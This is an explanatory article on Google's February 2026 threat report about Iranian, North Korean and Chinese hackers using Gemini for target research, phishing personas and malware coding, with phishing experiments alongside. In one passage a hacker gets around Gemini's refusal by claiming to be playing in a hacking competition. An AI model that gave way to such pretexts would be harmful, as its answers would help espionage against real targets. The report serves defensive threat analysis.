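# Google's February 2026 report on state hackers' use of Gemini

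## The February 2026 report and the background it assumes

On 12 February 2026 Google published a report on how hackers had used its Gemini AI model and similar tools in the last three months of 2025. Gemini is a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to answer written requests, or prompts, with text or computer code. Some of the hackers worked for the governments of Iran and North Korea, and others were based in China. They used Gemini to look up targets, write deceptive messages and fix malicious code.

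*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is part of a series that the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks hackers and online influence campaigns, updates every few months. This edition came out just before the Munich Security Conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Its stated period is the fourth quarter of 2025, but GTIG applied that loosely. It had first seen one of the malware families in September, and its remark that attempts to copy Gemini are rising refers to the whole past year.

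GTIG's summary lists five subjects:

- Distillation attacks, also called model extraction: someone collects a model's answers without permission and trains another model on them.
- AI-augmented operations: hackers use an LLM as an assistant for researching targets and for phishing, which means deceiving people by message or website into giving up credentials or running malware.
- Agentic AI: hackers take an interest in AI agents, systems that carry out a task of several steps by choosing and using tools with little human direction.
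- AI-integrated malware: malicious software sends requests to Gemini while it runs and receives code in return.
- Underground services: criminals sell what they advertise as independent AI models, which in fact run on commercial ones.

The list only roughly matches the report's chapters. Agents are covered in some paragraphs of the account of coding, and propaganda has a chapter but isn't on the list. The distillation attacks came from companies and researchers, and GTIG saw none of the state-backed groups it tracks attack an AI model directly. Hultquist (2026), GTIG's chief analyst, covered the same five subjects six days later in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* and made a stronger claim about agents. He wrote that hackers "have begun to develop" agentic capabilities, while the report describes them as "beginning to show interest" in building some.

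### Who GTIG are and how they know

*Google rolls out new naming system for cyber threat actors* (Tarre, 2026) recounts that GTIG combines Google's older Threat Analysis Group with Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins for its clients. Google completed its purchase of Mandiant on 12 September 2022, placed it inside Google Cloud and kept the brand (Google, 2022). GTIG can therefore draw on evidence both from networks that hackers have already entered, where Mandiant's investigators work, and from Google's own services, including Gemini.

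Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described the method in an earlier report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025). Analysts start from groups they already follow, use technical signals to track those groups' infrastructure, and match the signals to activity on Google's platforms. Then they read the prompts, partly with an LLM's help. Many of the prompts look innocent on their own. GTIG wrote that the Chinese groups' requests resembled those of "an IT admin" trying to automate routine work. A question about managing user accounts on a Windows network becomes evidence of an intrusion only when the analyst knows who typed it. This method gives GTIG a much poorer view of groups it has not identified and of models that other companies run.

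Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, worked with GTIG to identify the distillation attacks. It uses GTIG's findings to change Gemini and its classifiers, which are separate models that label requests or answers so that Google can block or review them.

### APT, TEMP and UNC

Security companies give hacking groups code names because they can usually recognise a group's habits long before they can name its members. GTIG uses APT (advanced persistent threat) for government-backed hacking, with numbered names such as APT31 for groups that analysts consider well established. UNC, for "uncategorised", marks a cluster of activity that analysts track but have not merged into a named group. Mandiant's reason for having such a label is that network defenders struggle to deal with important threats in time if analysts set the bar for merging clusters too high. According to Infosecurity Europe,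 Mandiant uses an intermediate label, TEMP, once it can trace activity to a coherent group but cannot yet state the group's motives with high confidence.

GTIG can know which country is behind a group that has an UNC label. It calls UNC2970 a North Korean government-backed actor without qualification, but does not attribute UNC6418 to anyone. GTIG's confidence in linking activity to a named group also varies. Google Threat Intelligence's product documentation, *Suspected Attribution*, separates confirmed activity from suspected activity (high or moderate confidence of a link to the group) and possible association (low confidence). The February report, for example, describes activity "likely associated" with APT41, which is weaker than saying that APT41 did it.

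Many of these names have since changed. In July 2026 GTIG began replacing the separate Mandiant and Threat Analysis Group systems with two-word names whose second word shows the origin (CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea). In *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), GTIG keeps UNC for clusters in the early stages of investigation and warns against equating one company's groups with another's, since no two companies see the same activity. The table uses the February names and adds the new ones where GTIG has listed them.

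| Group | Country Google assigns | Use Google reports | Name since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC2970 | North Korea | Profiling defence and cybersecurity companies, job roles and salaries | none listed |
| APT42 | Iran | Finding email addresses, inventing pretexts, translating; debugging and writing code for malicious tools | CALANQUE ION |
| TEMP.Hex | China | Compiling details on individuals, some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations | BASIN CASTLE |
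| APT31 | China | Automating the analysis of vulnerabilities and planning tests against US targets | TIDE CASTLE |
| UNC795 | China | Fixing code, research, building an AI tool to audit code | none listed |
| APT41 (likely) | China | Explaining open-source tools, fixing and translating code | SPIRE CASTLE |
| UNC6418 | None | Seeking account credentials and email addresses | none listed |
| UNC5356 | None (financially motivated) | Link to a phishing kit whose makers probably used Lovable AI, a non-Google coding service | none listed |

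Russia is missing from the table because GTIG named no Russian group, although its summary includes Russia among the countries whose hackers used AI in late 2025.

### The attack lifecycle

GTIG sorts what hackers asked Gemini by the stage of an intrusion that the answer would serve. Google Cloud's *Targeted attack life cycle* sets out Mandiant's model of those stages:

1. Initial reconnaissance. The attacker studies an organisation's systems and employees and plans a way in.
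2. Initial compromise. The attacker gets malicious code to run on at least one machine, usually by deceiving someone or by exploiting a flaw in a system that faces the internet.
3. Establish foothold. The attacker secures continued control of that machine, typically by installing a backdoor, a hidden way to return.
4. Escalate privileges. The attacker gains wider access, for instance by stealing passwords or recording keystrokes.
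5. Internal reconnaissance. The attacker explores the network from inside to learn where the valuable information sits and who is responsible for what.
6. Move laterally. The attacker uses the accounts gained so far to reach other machines.
7. Maintain presence. The attacker installs further backdoors, or uses the company's own remote-access service, so as to keep access.
8. Complete mission. The attacker steals the data, or disrupts or destroys systems.

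Real attacks do not always keep to this order. GTIG's phrase "post-compromise" covers whatever happens once the attacker is in.

The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* charts how one China-linked group's prompts to Gemini fit the scheme. The group asked for phishing material, which serves the initial compromise. To keep its access, it asked for web shells, which are scripts that let an intruder control a web server remotely. It also asked for commands to compress the past year's smaller files in a directory, which GTIG read as preparation for theft.

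When GTIG writes that hackers use AI across "all stages" of the lifecycle, it means that at least one of them asked for help with each kind of task. It does not follow that Gemini carried out an attack from beginning to end, and in a case like this one a person still had to act on the answer. Stages are also hard to compare between reports, because the January 2025 chart used a different scheme of seven stages, including one for building the weapon before delivery, which Mandiant's model does not have.

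### A chat window and an API

How much a person has to do depends on how the request reaches the model. In the Gemini web application, a person types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do next. GTIG's January 2025 findings on state-backed groups covered only this application.

An application programming interface, or API, lets a program send the requests instead. The programmer puts an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill, in the code. The program sends the key with a prompt, Google's servers send back text, and the program uses that text as the programmer specified. If the text is computer code, the program can run it without anyone reading it.

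Malware can get part of its code from Gemini through an API during an attack. An API also makes it practical to send the very large number of questions needed to copy a model, and to resell access to a commercial model under another name. Because the key identifies the account, someone who steals one can send requests at the owner's expense. Hackers don't need an API for target research or phishing, since a chat window is enough.

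### From January 2025 to February 2026

The January 2025 report was GTIG's baseline. A Google spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* that the research took place during 2024. GTIG found government-backed groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, including over 20 groups backed by China, over ten by Iran, nine by North Korea and three by Russia. The Iranian groups used it most. Gemini mainly made the groups more productive by helping them fix code, do research and translate. Their attempts to get around its safeguards were crude, often using prompts copied from public websites, and they failed. GTIG concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

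Ten months later, the November 2025 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* opened by announcing that adversaries were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". GTIG had found malware that queried an LLM while running. APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine, which was the first time GTIG had seen malware query an LLM in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen rather than Gemini, and another program, PROMPTFLUX, did call Gemini but could not yet break into anything. Gemini's safeguards had also become easier to get around. After Gemini declined to identify weaknesses in a compromised system, one China-linked hacker claimed to be playing in a hacking competition and got useful answers.

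Joyce (2025), writing in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* as the head of Google's threat intelligence business, called this a new phase. The phase was narrow, resting on five malware families, two of which were still experimental. In the November report, GTIG says several times that Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups' day-to-day use of Gemini resembled the activity it described in January, which made the groups more productive but did not give them novel capabilities. The February 2026 report again begins with "productivity gains", so the three reports do not show the steady escalation their headlines suggest.

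### Essential tools and no breakthrough

The rest of the report depends on two judgements that GTIG made in one paragraph of the February summary. GTIG wrote that LLMs "have become essential tools" for government-backed hackers, who use them for technical research, targeting and writing phishing messages quickly. But it had not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

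Both can be true, because a tool can be indispensable to the people who use it without letting them do anything new. Suppose a group wants to phish engineers in a language that none of its members speaks well. Before LLMs, it needed a translator or had to send clumsy messages. Now it can write fluent ones in minutes and send more of them. That changes the group's daily work a great deal, but the attack is still phishing, and it still fails if the engineer does not respond. In January 2025, GTIG had similarly compared LLMs in skilled hands to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that save both security testers and intruders from building everything themselves.

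"Essential" is nevertheless a strong word for the evidence. The February report shows that groups used Gemini, and that one of them, UNC795, used it several days a week. It does not show how well they would have done without it, and it gives no count of groups or accounts, so readers cannot judge how common such use is.

GTIG's other judgement, that it has "not yet observed" a breakthrough, is limited by what it was in a position to observe, and GTIG does not define a breakthrough. Hackers' use of Gemini can also do harm without one. A security team that can deal with ten convincing phishing messages a week may not cope with two hundred, even if they all use an old trick.

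It is also a judgement about late 2025. By May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* was describing attackers' "industrial-scale application" of generative models. The edition of 16 November 2026 is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", and the accompanying announcement, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), describes a shift to autonomous attacks.

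## How the North Korean group UNC2970 profiled defence and security staff

UNC2970's use of Gemini was among the simplest in the February report. The North Korean group looked up companies, jobs and salaries, as a job seeker might. The requests matter because UNC2970 breaks into organisations by pretending to recruit their staff, for which it needs the same information as a real recruiter.

### UNC2970, Lazarus and Operation Dream Job

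Mandiant has tracked UNC2970 since 2021. In *Stealing the LIGHTSHOW (Part One)* (2023), it said with high confidence that UNC2970 is the same group as TEMP.Hermit, which has been active since at least 2013 and has mostly targeted organisations in South Korea. Galli, Ion and colleagues were more cautious in *An Offer You Can Refuse* (2024), writing that the two groups' activities overlap and that UNC2970's link to North Korea is suspected. Mandiant also links UNC2970 to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency, according to Security Boulevard's *North Korean Group Uses Fake Job Offers to Target Energy, Aerospace Sectors* (2024).

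Journalists often treat "Lazarus Group" as another name for UNC2970, as The Hacker News (2026) does, but Lazarus is a much wider label. Sekoia's *Beyond Lazarus*, written with the security company Kudelski Security in September 2026, divides what used to be called Lazarus into six clusters. An attack that one company attributes to Lazarus may therefore be the work of a North Korean team other than UNC2970.

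Mandiant found that UNC2970's operations overlap in several ways with Operation Dream Job, a long-running campaign of fake job offers. A fake job offer alone isn't enough to identify UNC2970, since the Iranian group UNC1549 runs similar campaigns, as The Hacker News notes. Analysts also compare the malware, the servers and the choice of victims.

### The fake-recruiter method

The attackers first choose a company to impersonate and a job to offer. In a June 2024 attack on a multinational energy company, UNC2970 used a vice-president's job at BAE, a defence company, as bait. The group had slightly altered a real job description. Galli and colleagues found that it had removed a requirement for United States Air Force or similar experience and a preference for candidates in McLean, Virginia. They thought the changes were probably meant to fit the victim's profile, in which case the attackers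 already knew something about the person. They also noticed that the jobs were senior, and inferred that the group wanted people with access to confidential information.

The next step is to create a fake recruiter. Mandiant found that UNC2970 kept a set of LinkedIn accounts that imitated real people. The group had designed them carefully, so that a target who looked up the recruiter would find a believable career history.

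The recruiter then writes to the target, usually on LinkedIn or by email, and tries to move the conversation to WhatsApp. This gives the attackers time to build trust and takes the exchange off systems that an employer monitors. In at least one case, UNC2970 kept talking to a victim after security software detected the malware, and asked for screenshots of the warning.

Finally, the recruiter sends a file. In the campaigns that Mandiant investigated from June 2022, this was often a Word document with a job description, which fetched malicious code when the victim opened it. One victim received an apparent skills test and had to run an altered copy of a remote-access program to take it. By 2024, the group was sending an encrypted PDF with a modified version of SumatraPDF, a free document viewer. The PDF opened only in that viewer, so victims had to run the attackers' program to read the job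 description. While displaying it, the program installed MISTPEN, a backdoor that downloads and runs further malware. The group had made its version by changing a copy of SumatraPDF's public source code, not by exploiting a flaw in the viewer.

UNC2970 was probably still using this method shortly before the period that the February report covers. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, investigated an intrusion at the Asian subsidiary of a large European manufacturer and attributed it to UNC2970 with medium confidence. Gurucul's *Pain in the Mist Navigating DreamJob Arsenal* (2025) dates the intrusion to August 2025. It began with a WhatsApp message to a project engineer and involved an altered PDF reader and a variant of MISTPEN.

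TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google* describes a further wave in the summer of 2026, which used fake vacancies at the defence company Lockheed Martin and the business Enveil to target mainly defence and aerospace organisations. The security company Check Point confirmed activity in France, Germany, Brazil and India. Websites imitating real companies appeared at the top of search results, and one offered another altered PDF viewer. The attackers also used a zero-day, a flaw that had no fix yet, to take full control of Windows computers. Microsoft fixed it on 11 August.

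Check Point attributed this wave to Lazarus. Hive Pro's *Operation Dream Job* reports that the attackers used MISTPEN, which suggests UNC2970 was responsible. But related North Korean groups share malware, so this isn't conclusive. TechRadar's account doesn't mention any use of AI.

Other North Korean groups pose as employers. In September 2026, the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia warned about one called WaterPlum, which targets job seekers' cryptocurrency and data. It had infected more than 30,000 devices, according to *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026).

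### What the group asked Gemini for

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), UNC2970 used Gemini to search for information on major cybersecurity and defence companies and to map specific technical job roles and salaries. GTIG says the group was combining open-source intelligence (OSINT), meaning information from public sources, to profile valuable targets and plan campaigns. It does not say which request served which purpose, but the earlier campaigns suggest how each could help.

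| Information requested | Step it could serve | What a fake recruiter gains |
|---|---|---|
| Major cybersecurity and defence companies | Choosing a company | A list of employers to attack or to impersonate |
| Specific technical job roles | Choosing a role and preparing the job description | The right job title, and an idea of which employees handle valuable information |
| Salaries | Approaching the victim | An offer that is tempting but still believable |

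UNC2970 had shown an interest in cybersecurity companies before. Mandiant suspected that the group specifically targeted security researchers in its June 2022 attack on an American technology company. Researchers may know about unpublished software flaws or have access to their clients' networks.

GTIG reports that UNC2970 used Gemini to do research for the first steps of the method. It speaks of profiling "high-value targets" but doesn't mention requests about named people. It also doesn't say that the group used Gemini to write messages, create LinkedIn accounts or prepare the malicious file, although the case appears in a chapter on phishing, just after a passage about models that keep up convincing conversations with victims.

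A search engine could have found the same information, since companies publish job titles and often salaries in their advertisements. A model mainly saves the work of compiling it. Suppose an operator wants to know which of twenty defence companies employ radar engineers, what each calls the job and how much it pays. With a search engine, the operator has to open dozens of pages, perhaps in a foreign language, and copy the answers into a list. Gemini can draft and translate the list from one request. Some salaries may be wrong, but a recruiter's offer only has to sound plausible.

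GTIG similarly argues that LLMs let hackers in general skip much of the manual labour of profiling victims, but it doesn't estimate how much time UNC2970 saved. The group had managed well enough without a model. In 2024 it copied a real advertisement and deleted two lines, which takes a few minutes. Gemini would help more if the group wanted to cover many more companies and professions with the same number of staff, but GTIG doesn't report whether it did.

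### Why the requests look ordinary

An engineer thinking of leaving a defence company might ask Gemini which competitors are hiring, what the jobs are called and what they pay. A real recruiter's requests would look even more like UNC2970's, because recruiters compare many companies and roles at once. None of these people needs to mention an attack, and the answers are harmless in themselves, so the hackers' requests are harder to recognise as suspicious and refuse than a request for malware.

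GTIG acknowledges that UNC2970's activity "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance". Like the Chinese groups' routine-looking requests, UNC2970's questions can be identified as malicious mostly by who sent them. If a member of UNC2970 used an account that GTIG had not linked to the group, the same questions would probably go unnoticed.

If Gemini refused every question about salaries at defence companies, nearly all the people affected would be innocent. Other attackers pose the same problem. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers' most common use of LLMs "mirrors that of standard users", who do research and solve technical problems.

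### What Google did not disclose

GTIG does not say how many accounts UNC2970 used or how many prompts it sent, so the profiling could have been a systematic project or one person's work over an afternoon. GTIG published a sample of another group's prompts but none of UNC2970's. It also does not name the companies the group researched or say whether Gemini refused any of the requests. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, but the group could keep whatever it had already learned.

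The report names no victims and does not trace any break-in to the profiling. GTIG saw another group, UNC6418, send phishing messages to the same accounts it had looked up with Gemini, but the report describes no such sequence for UNC2970. The attacks of August 2025 and summer 2026 fit UNC2970's method, but the first came before the last quarter of 2025 and the second more than six months after it. Neither Orange Cyberdefense's findings nor TechRadar's account connects them to Gemini.

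The evidence shows only that UNC2970, which has a long record of impersonating recruiters, used Gemini to collect information that recruiters need. That record makes GTIG's view that the group was preparing for phishing convincing, but nobody outside Google can tell whether the research led to a better lure, or to any lure at all.

### Two other Google reports from the same week

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had published *Threats to the defense industrial base* two days earlier, on 10 February (Phillips, 2026, *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*), and it helps to explain UNC2970's interest in jobs. The report identifies attacks on employees and on the hiring process as a major theme, and notes that they often happen where a company's security team cannot see them. People tend to discuss a possible new job on personal accounts and phones,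 which their current employer usually doesn't monitor.

According to The Hacker News, an Iranian group, UNC6446, has also exploited this by hiding malware in programs for writing CVs and taking personality tests. North Koreans also apply for jobs under false identities. In April 2025, GTIG described one such worker who used at least 12 personas in late 2024 and looked for jobs in Europe, particularly with defence companies and governments. An employer can check an applicant's identity, but it has little chance to check a recruiter who contacts one of its engineers privately.

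In its summary of the defence report, The Hacker News devotes only part of one sentence to UNC2970's use of AI, reporting that the group relied on AI tools for reconnaissance. The rest of the entry describes the group's fake job offers to people in aerospace, defence and energy.

Mandiant had published the other report, *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026), on 9 February. It reconstructs an attack on a financial technology company that deals in cryptocurrency. The attacker was UNC1069, a separate, financially motivated group with a suspected North Korean link that has been active since at least 2018. The group had taken over the Telegram account of an executive at another cryptocurrency company, and used it to befriend the victim and send an invitation to a 30-minute meeting. The link led to a fake Zoom page,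 where the victim reported seeing what looked like a deepfake (a video made or altered with AI) of a third company's chief executive.

The call appeared to have a sound problem. The attackers supplied commands that would supposedly fix it, and one of them started the infection. Mandiant later found seven families of malware on the victim's computer, an unusually large number for an attack on one person. The malware collected passwords, browser data and messages, which the group could use both to steal cryptocurrency and to impersonate the victim in later attacks.

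Inman and Hernandez note that UNC1069 is known to use Gemini for research and to develop its tools. But they found no forensic evidence that an AI model made the video in this attack, so for this incident the term "AI-enabled" in their title is based on what the victim remembered and on the group's previous behaviour. Much of the deception did not require AI, because the first message came from a real executive's account.

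Mandiant documented UNC1069's break-in in detail but did not confirm that AI played a part. Google saw UNC2970 using AI but reported no resulting break-in. GTIG's Hultquist told The Record that North Korea and Iran were early to adopt AI for deceiving people. Both cases are consistent with that, but neither shows how much AI improved the deception.

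## How other groups researched targets and wrote phishing messages

Google linked two other groups' questions to Gemini to attacks on the same or similar people. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) wrote in February that it had seen "direct and indirect links" between the misuse of Gemini in late 2025 and real operations. The clearest direct link involves UNC6418, while the link for the Chinese group TEMP.Hex is looser. Iran's APT42 made the fullest use of Gemini for deception, but GTIG describes only the group's preparations.

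### UNC6418, TEMP.Hex and APT42

The unattributed group UNC6418 asked Gemini for sensitive account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw the group phish all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The match is unlikely to be chance, so it is good evidence that the group used Gemini to prepare the attack. The group may not have needed Gemini, though, since many organisations publish staff addresses on their websites. GTIG doesn't say what Gemini answered or whether anyone fell for the messages. If Gemini had supplied working passwords, the group would have had less reason to phish the same accounts, although phishing can also serve to install malware.

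TEMP.Hex, which Infosecurity Magazine equates with the group other companies call Mustang Panda, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on particular people, including some in Pakistan. It also collected data on the structure and operations of separatist organisations in various countries. GTIG saw no direct targeting as a result, but soon afterwards TEMP.Hex included "similar targets in Pakistan" in a campaign. GTIG doesn't explain how similar they were. If TEMP.Hex already had orders to spy on people in Pakistan, those orders would account for both the research and the campaign, which might have looked the same without Gemini. GTIG reports no later attack on the separatist organisations.

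APT42 used Gemini for more of the steps in deceiving a target. The group asked for the official email addresses of specific entities and researched potential business partners to find a credible pretext for an approach. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. Gemini translated in both directions and explained phrases and references that a non-native speaker might miss.

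An attacker can use a target's biography to work out whom the target would expect to hear from. If it mentions a book on water policy, the attacker could pose as the organiser of a conference on the subject. Attackers can do this without AI, but then they have to know enough about the field to invent a plausible organiser, and perhaps write as that person in a foreign language.

GTIG does not name any of APT42's targets or report that the group sent any message it prepared with Gemini. The group, which also used Gemini to develop malware, presumably meant to use the personas. But there is no observed attack to compare with the prompts, so the link to a real operation is weaker than in the other two cases.

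### Organisation charts and a target's computer

By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had seen hackers ask models for more detailed information about large companies, including their third-party relationships and the organisation charts of departments, especially finance, internal security and human resources. Such a chart can show an attacker who handles payments and whose name would make a message to that person more convincing. GTIG is concerned that this information helps attackers create better lures for people with administrative privileges or access to sensitive data.

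One hacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer and asked Gemini to find photographs of the person using it. GTIG notes that such research often comes before an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) tailored to the victim's equipment, so the hacker's questions probably had little to do with writing a convincing message. GTIG doesn't say whether Gemini found any photographs, or whether the charts or the computer research led to an attack.

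According to Ynet's *Google: Iran Has Moved to Using AI in Its Cyber Operations* (Kahan, 2026), Google reported in September 2026 that Iranian and Chinese hackers were using language models to create fake personas. Iranian hackers therefore continued to use language models this way after Google disabled APT42's accounts.

### Rapport-building phishing

In what GTIG calls "rapport-building phishing", the attacker holds a conversation with the target before sending a malicious link or file, whereas an ordinary phishing email asks for a click straight away. The attacker uses a model to keep the conversation believable over many messages. The first message might contain only a question about the target's work, so a security filter has no link or attachment to examine and the recipient has little reason not to reply. When the link or file arrives later, it seems to come from an acquaintance.

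UNC2970's fake recruiters built trust this way before the period the February report covers. The work is slow because the operator has to remember what the persona has said and keep the same tone, possibly in a second language. A model given the earlier messages can draft the next reply in seconds, so one operator can keep more conversations going.

KnowBe4's *Iranian APT Launches AI-Assisted Spear Phishing Attacks* quotes researchers who think AI is particularly useful to APT42 because the group already relied on long exchanges, and AI makes it easier to keep a persona coherent across languages and channels. GTIG instead presents the use of models to build rapport with targets as a general development. Its account of APT42 mentions personas and translation but not a model conducting the conversation.

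Fluent models have also made bad writing a much less useful warning sign of phishing. People learned to distrust messages with poor grammar, awkward phrasing or cultural mistakes, but a model corrects these and can also imitate the professional tone of the target's own organisation. Bad writing is still suspicious, but people can no longer trust a message because it is well written.

The closest experiment to rapport-building phishing concerns romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals befriend or court people online for weeks before steering them into fraudulent investments. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners presented as human, one of which was an LLM. The participants trusted the LLM significantly more than the human, and compliance with its requests was 46%, compared with 18% for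 the human's. If those are shares of all the participants, the difference is about six people.

Gressel and colleagues also tested three widely used content filters, none of which detected the romance-baiting conversations. This probably applies to espionage too, because a friendly exchange looks just as harmless when a spy conducts it. The compliance rates are less likely to apply, because people who have signed up to chat with strangers have less reason to be careful than a defence official who hears from one.

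### Measured effects of AI-written phishing

Experiments with single emails have involved many more people, although an early one had only 101 participants. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited them around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly assigned them to four groups. For two groups, a tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a matching email. In one of these groups, a human could correct the result before the tool sent it. The third group received an email written by human experts, and the fourth received a message adapted from ordinary spam.

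The fully automated emails and the experts' email each got 54% of recipients to click on the link. But each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click changed the rate by about four percentage points. The experts had also written a single email for their whole group, offering research jobs in many disciplines, so the experiment did not compare AI with an expert who had studied each target.

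The savings in time were clearer. Heiding and colleagues researched and wrote emails for four targets by hand, which took about 34 minutes each. Correcting the AI's research and text took under three minutes, and a fully automated email cost about four cents. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment with the same participants, so it isn't a second trial.

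A study from 2026 is far larger. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig, as part of its regular security training. Starting with only an email address, their program worked in four steps:

1. It searched the web for the address and extracted what the first five results revealed about the person.
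2. It turned this information into a short profile.
3. It chose a suitable fake sender, such as a conference organiser.
4. It wrote an email from that sender to the target.

A senior researcher did the same job by hand for 100 randomly chosen people, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Other employees received either a generic password-reset email written by a human or a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

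| Experiment | Email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Adapted spam | about 25 | 12% |
| | One email by human experts | about 25 | 54% |
| | Personalised by AI | 25 | 54% |
| | Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 26 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| | Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| | Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
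| | Personalised by a human | 99 | 24.2% |

The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, which is how the other 2026 figures are calculated, it would be 10.4%.

Personalisation by AI probably raises the click rate by less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. The personalised emails went only to people about whom the program could find information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had no such information online. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the email and on how much information there was. Compared with this group, personalisation still helped, but by less. The emails also had different subjects, and a conference invitation may be more attractive than a password reset.

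Longer profiles of targets did not produce better lures. Only 6.3% of the people with the longest profiles clicked on the AI's personalised emails, about half the rate of everyone else. Models given a lot of material tended to paraphrase it and stray from the person's actual interests, so the emails contained fewer recognisable details. Compiling a long dossier, as TEMP.Hex did, may help an attacker less than choosing two relevant facts from it.

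Some features of the experiment probably lowered the click rates. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used small, freely available models on their own hardware. On the other hand, the university had exempted the sending server from its spam filter, though this may have made little difference because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. The researchers advise organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of them work.

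Click rates also vary greatly between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment by Weinz and others with 36,699 participants, in which AI-written emails drew click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. So neither 54% nor 10% is a general success rate for AI-written phishing, and the difference between them does not show that AI became worse at it between 2024 and 2026.

State campaigns measure success differently from all these experiments. The researchers sent one email and counted clicks, but a click alone doesn't give an attacker a password or access to a network. A state-backed group may write to one official for weeks, and one success can make up for many failed attempts. Researchers can hardly reproduce this on real targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, treats direct tests on targeted individuals as a serious ethical problem, so it describes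 a study in which people rated how suspicious emails seemed.

The experiments also don't measure how much AI helps people who are already skilled at deception. Czybik and colleagues think their automated emails may not match attacks that intelligence services prepare over weeks, and they expect the method to appeal mainly to criminals who want many victims. In their experiment, a skilled person with seven minutes per target got more than twice the AI's click rate. That result suggests a group with a short list of valuable targets would do best to keep a person in charge and use a model for research and translation, which is roughly how APT42 used Gemini. More capable models may have narrowed the gap between the AI and the skilled person. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the models in the main experiment, but the researchers did not test whether its emails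 would get more clicks.

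## How Chinese and Iranian groups used Gemini for coding and technical research

APT42, the Iranian group that used Gemini to invent personas, also used it to develop malware. Two Chinese groups, UNC795 and one that is probably APT41, also used Gemini for programming. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described this work in a few sentences for each group and included none of their prompts or code. Its reports from November 2025 and May 2026 give more detail about similar requests.

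### UNC795, APT41 and APT42

UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and build tools for its intrusions. It also tried to create a program that would use AI to audit code for flaws. Software companies do this to repair their own code, but an intruder can use the same flaws to break in. GTIG doesn't say whether UNC795 finished the program or whose code it meant to examine.

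Two press accounts mention tools that GTIG's written description of UNC795 does not. SC Media's *Google Gemini weaponized in state-sponsored attacks* reports that the group used Gemini to develop web shells for controlling servers remotely. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* reports that the group also used it to develop scanners for servers that run PHP, a programming language common on websites.

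Hackers who were probably from APT41 several times gave Gemini the README page of an open-source tool, which describes what the tool does and how to run it, and asked for an explanation and examples of use. Many programmers do the same with unfamiliar tools. Reading one such page may take half an hour, or longer in a foreign language, so someone comparing a dozen tools before an attack can save significant time.

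The same hackers used Gemini to troubleshoot errors as they worked and to translate code between programming languages, which GTIG doesn't name. Translation would suit APT41 because it has a history of attacking many operating systems on computers and phones, and programmers often have to rewrite a program before it will run on another system.

Hackers associated with APT41 had already sought this kind of help in August 2025, according to the November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's report. They wanted support with C++ and Go code for several tools, including OSSTUN, the hackers' name for a framework that controls infected machines. They also asked about two public libraries for obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder for analysts and antivirus software to recognise.

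APT42 used Gemini to debug and generate code for new malware and to research ways of exploiting software flaws. One flaw it studied was in WinRAR, a file compression program, according to The National CIO Review's *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups for Recon*. That flaw was already listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so APT42 was learning to use a known weakness.

In an earlier and more unusual project, APT42 tried to build a "Data Processing Agent", which Google Threat Intelligence Group described in November 2025. The program would turn an operator's everyday-language questions into SQL, the standard language for searching databases. The questions concerned sensitive personal data, including who owns a phone number, where a person has travelled, and which people share some attribute. An intelligence officer who cannot program could then search the data directly.

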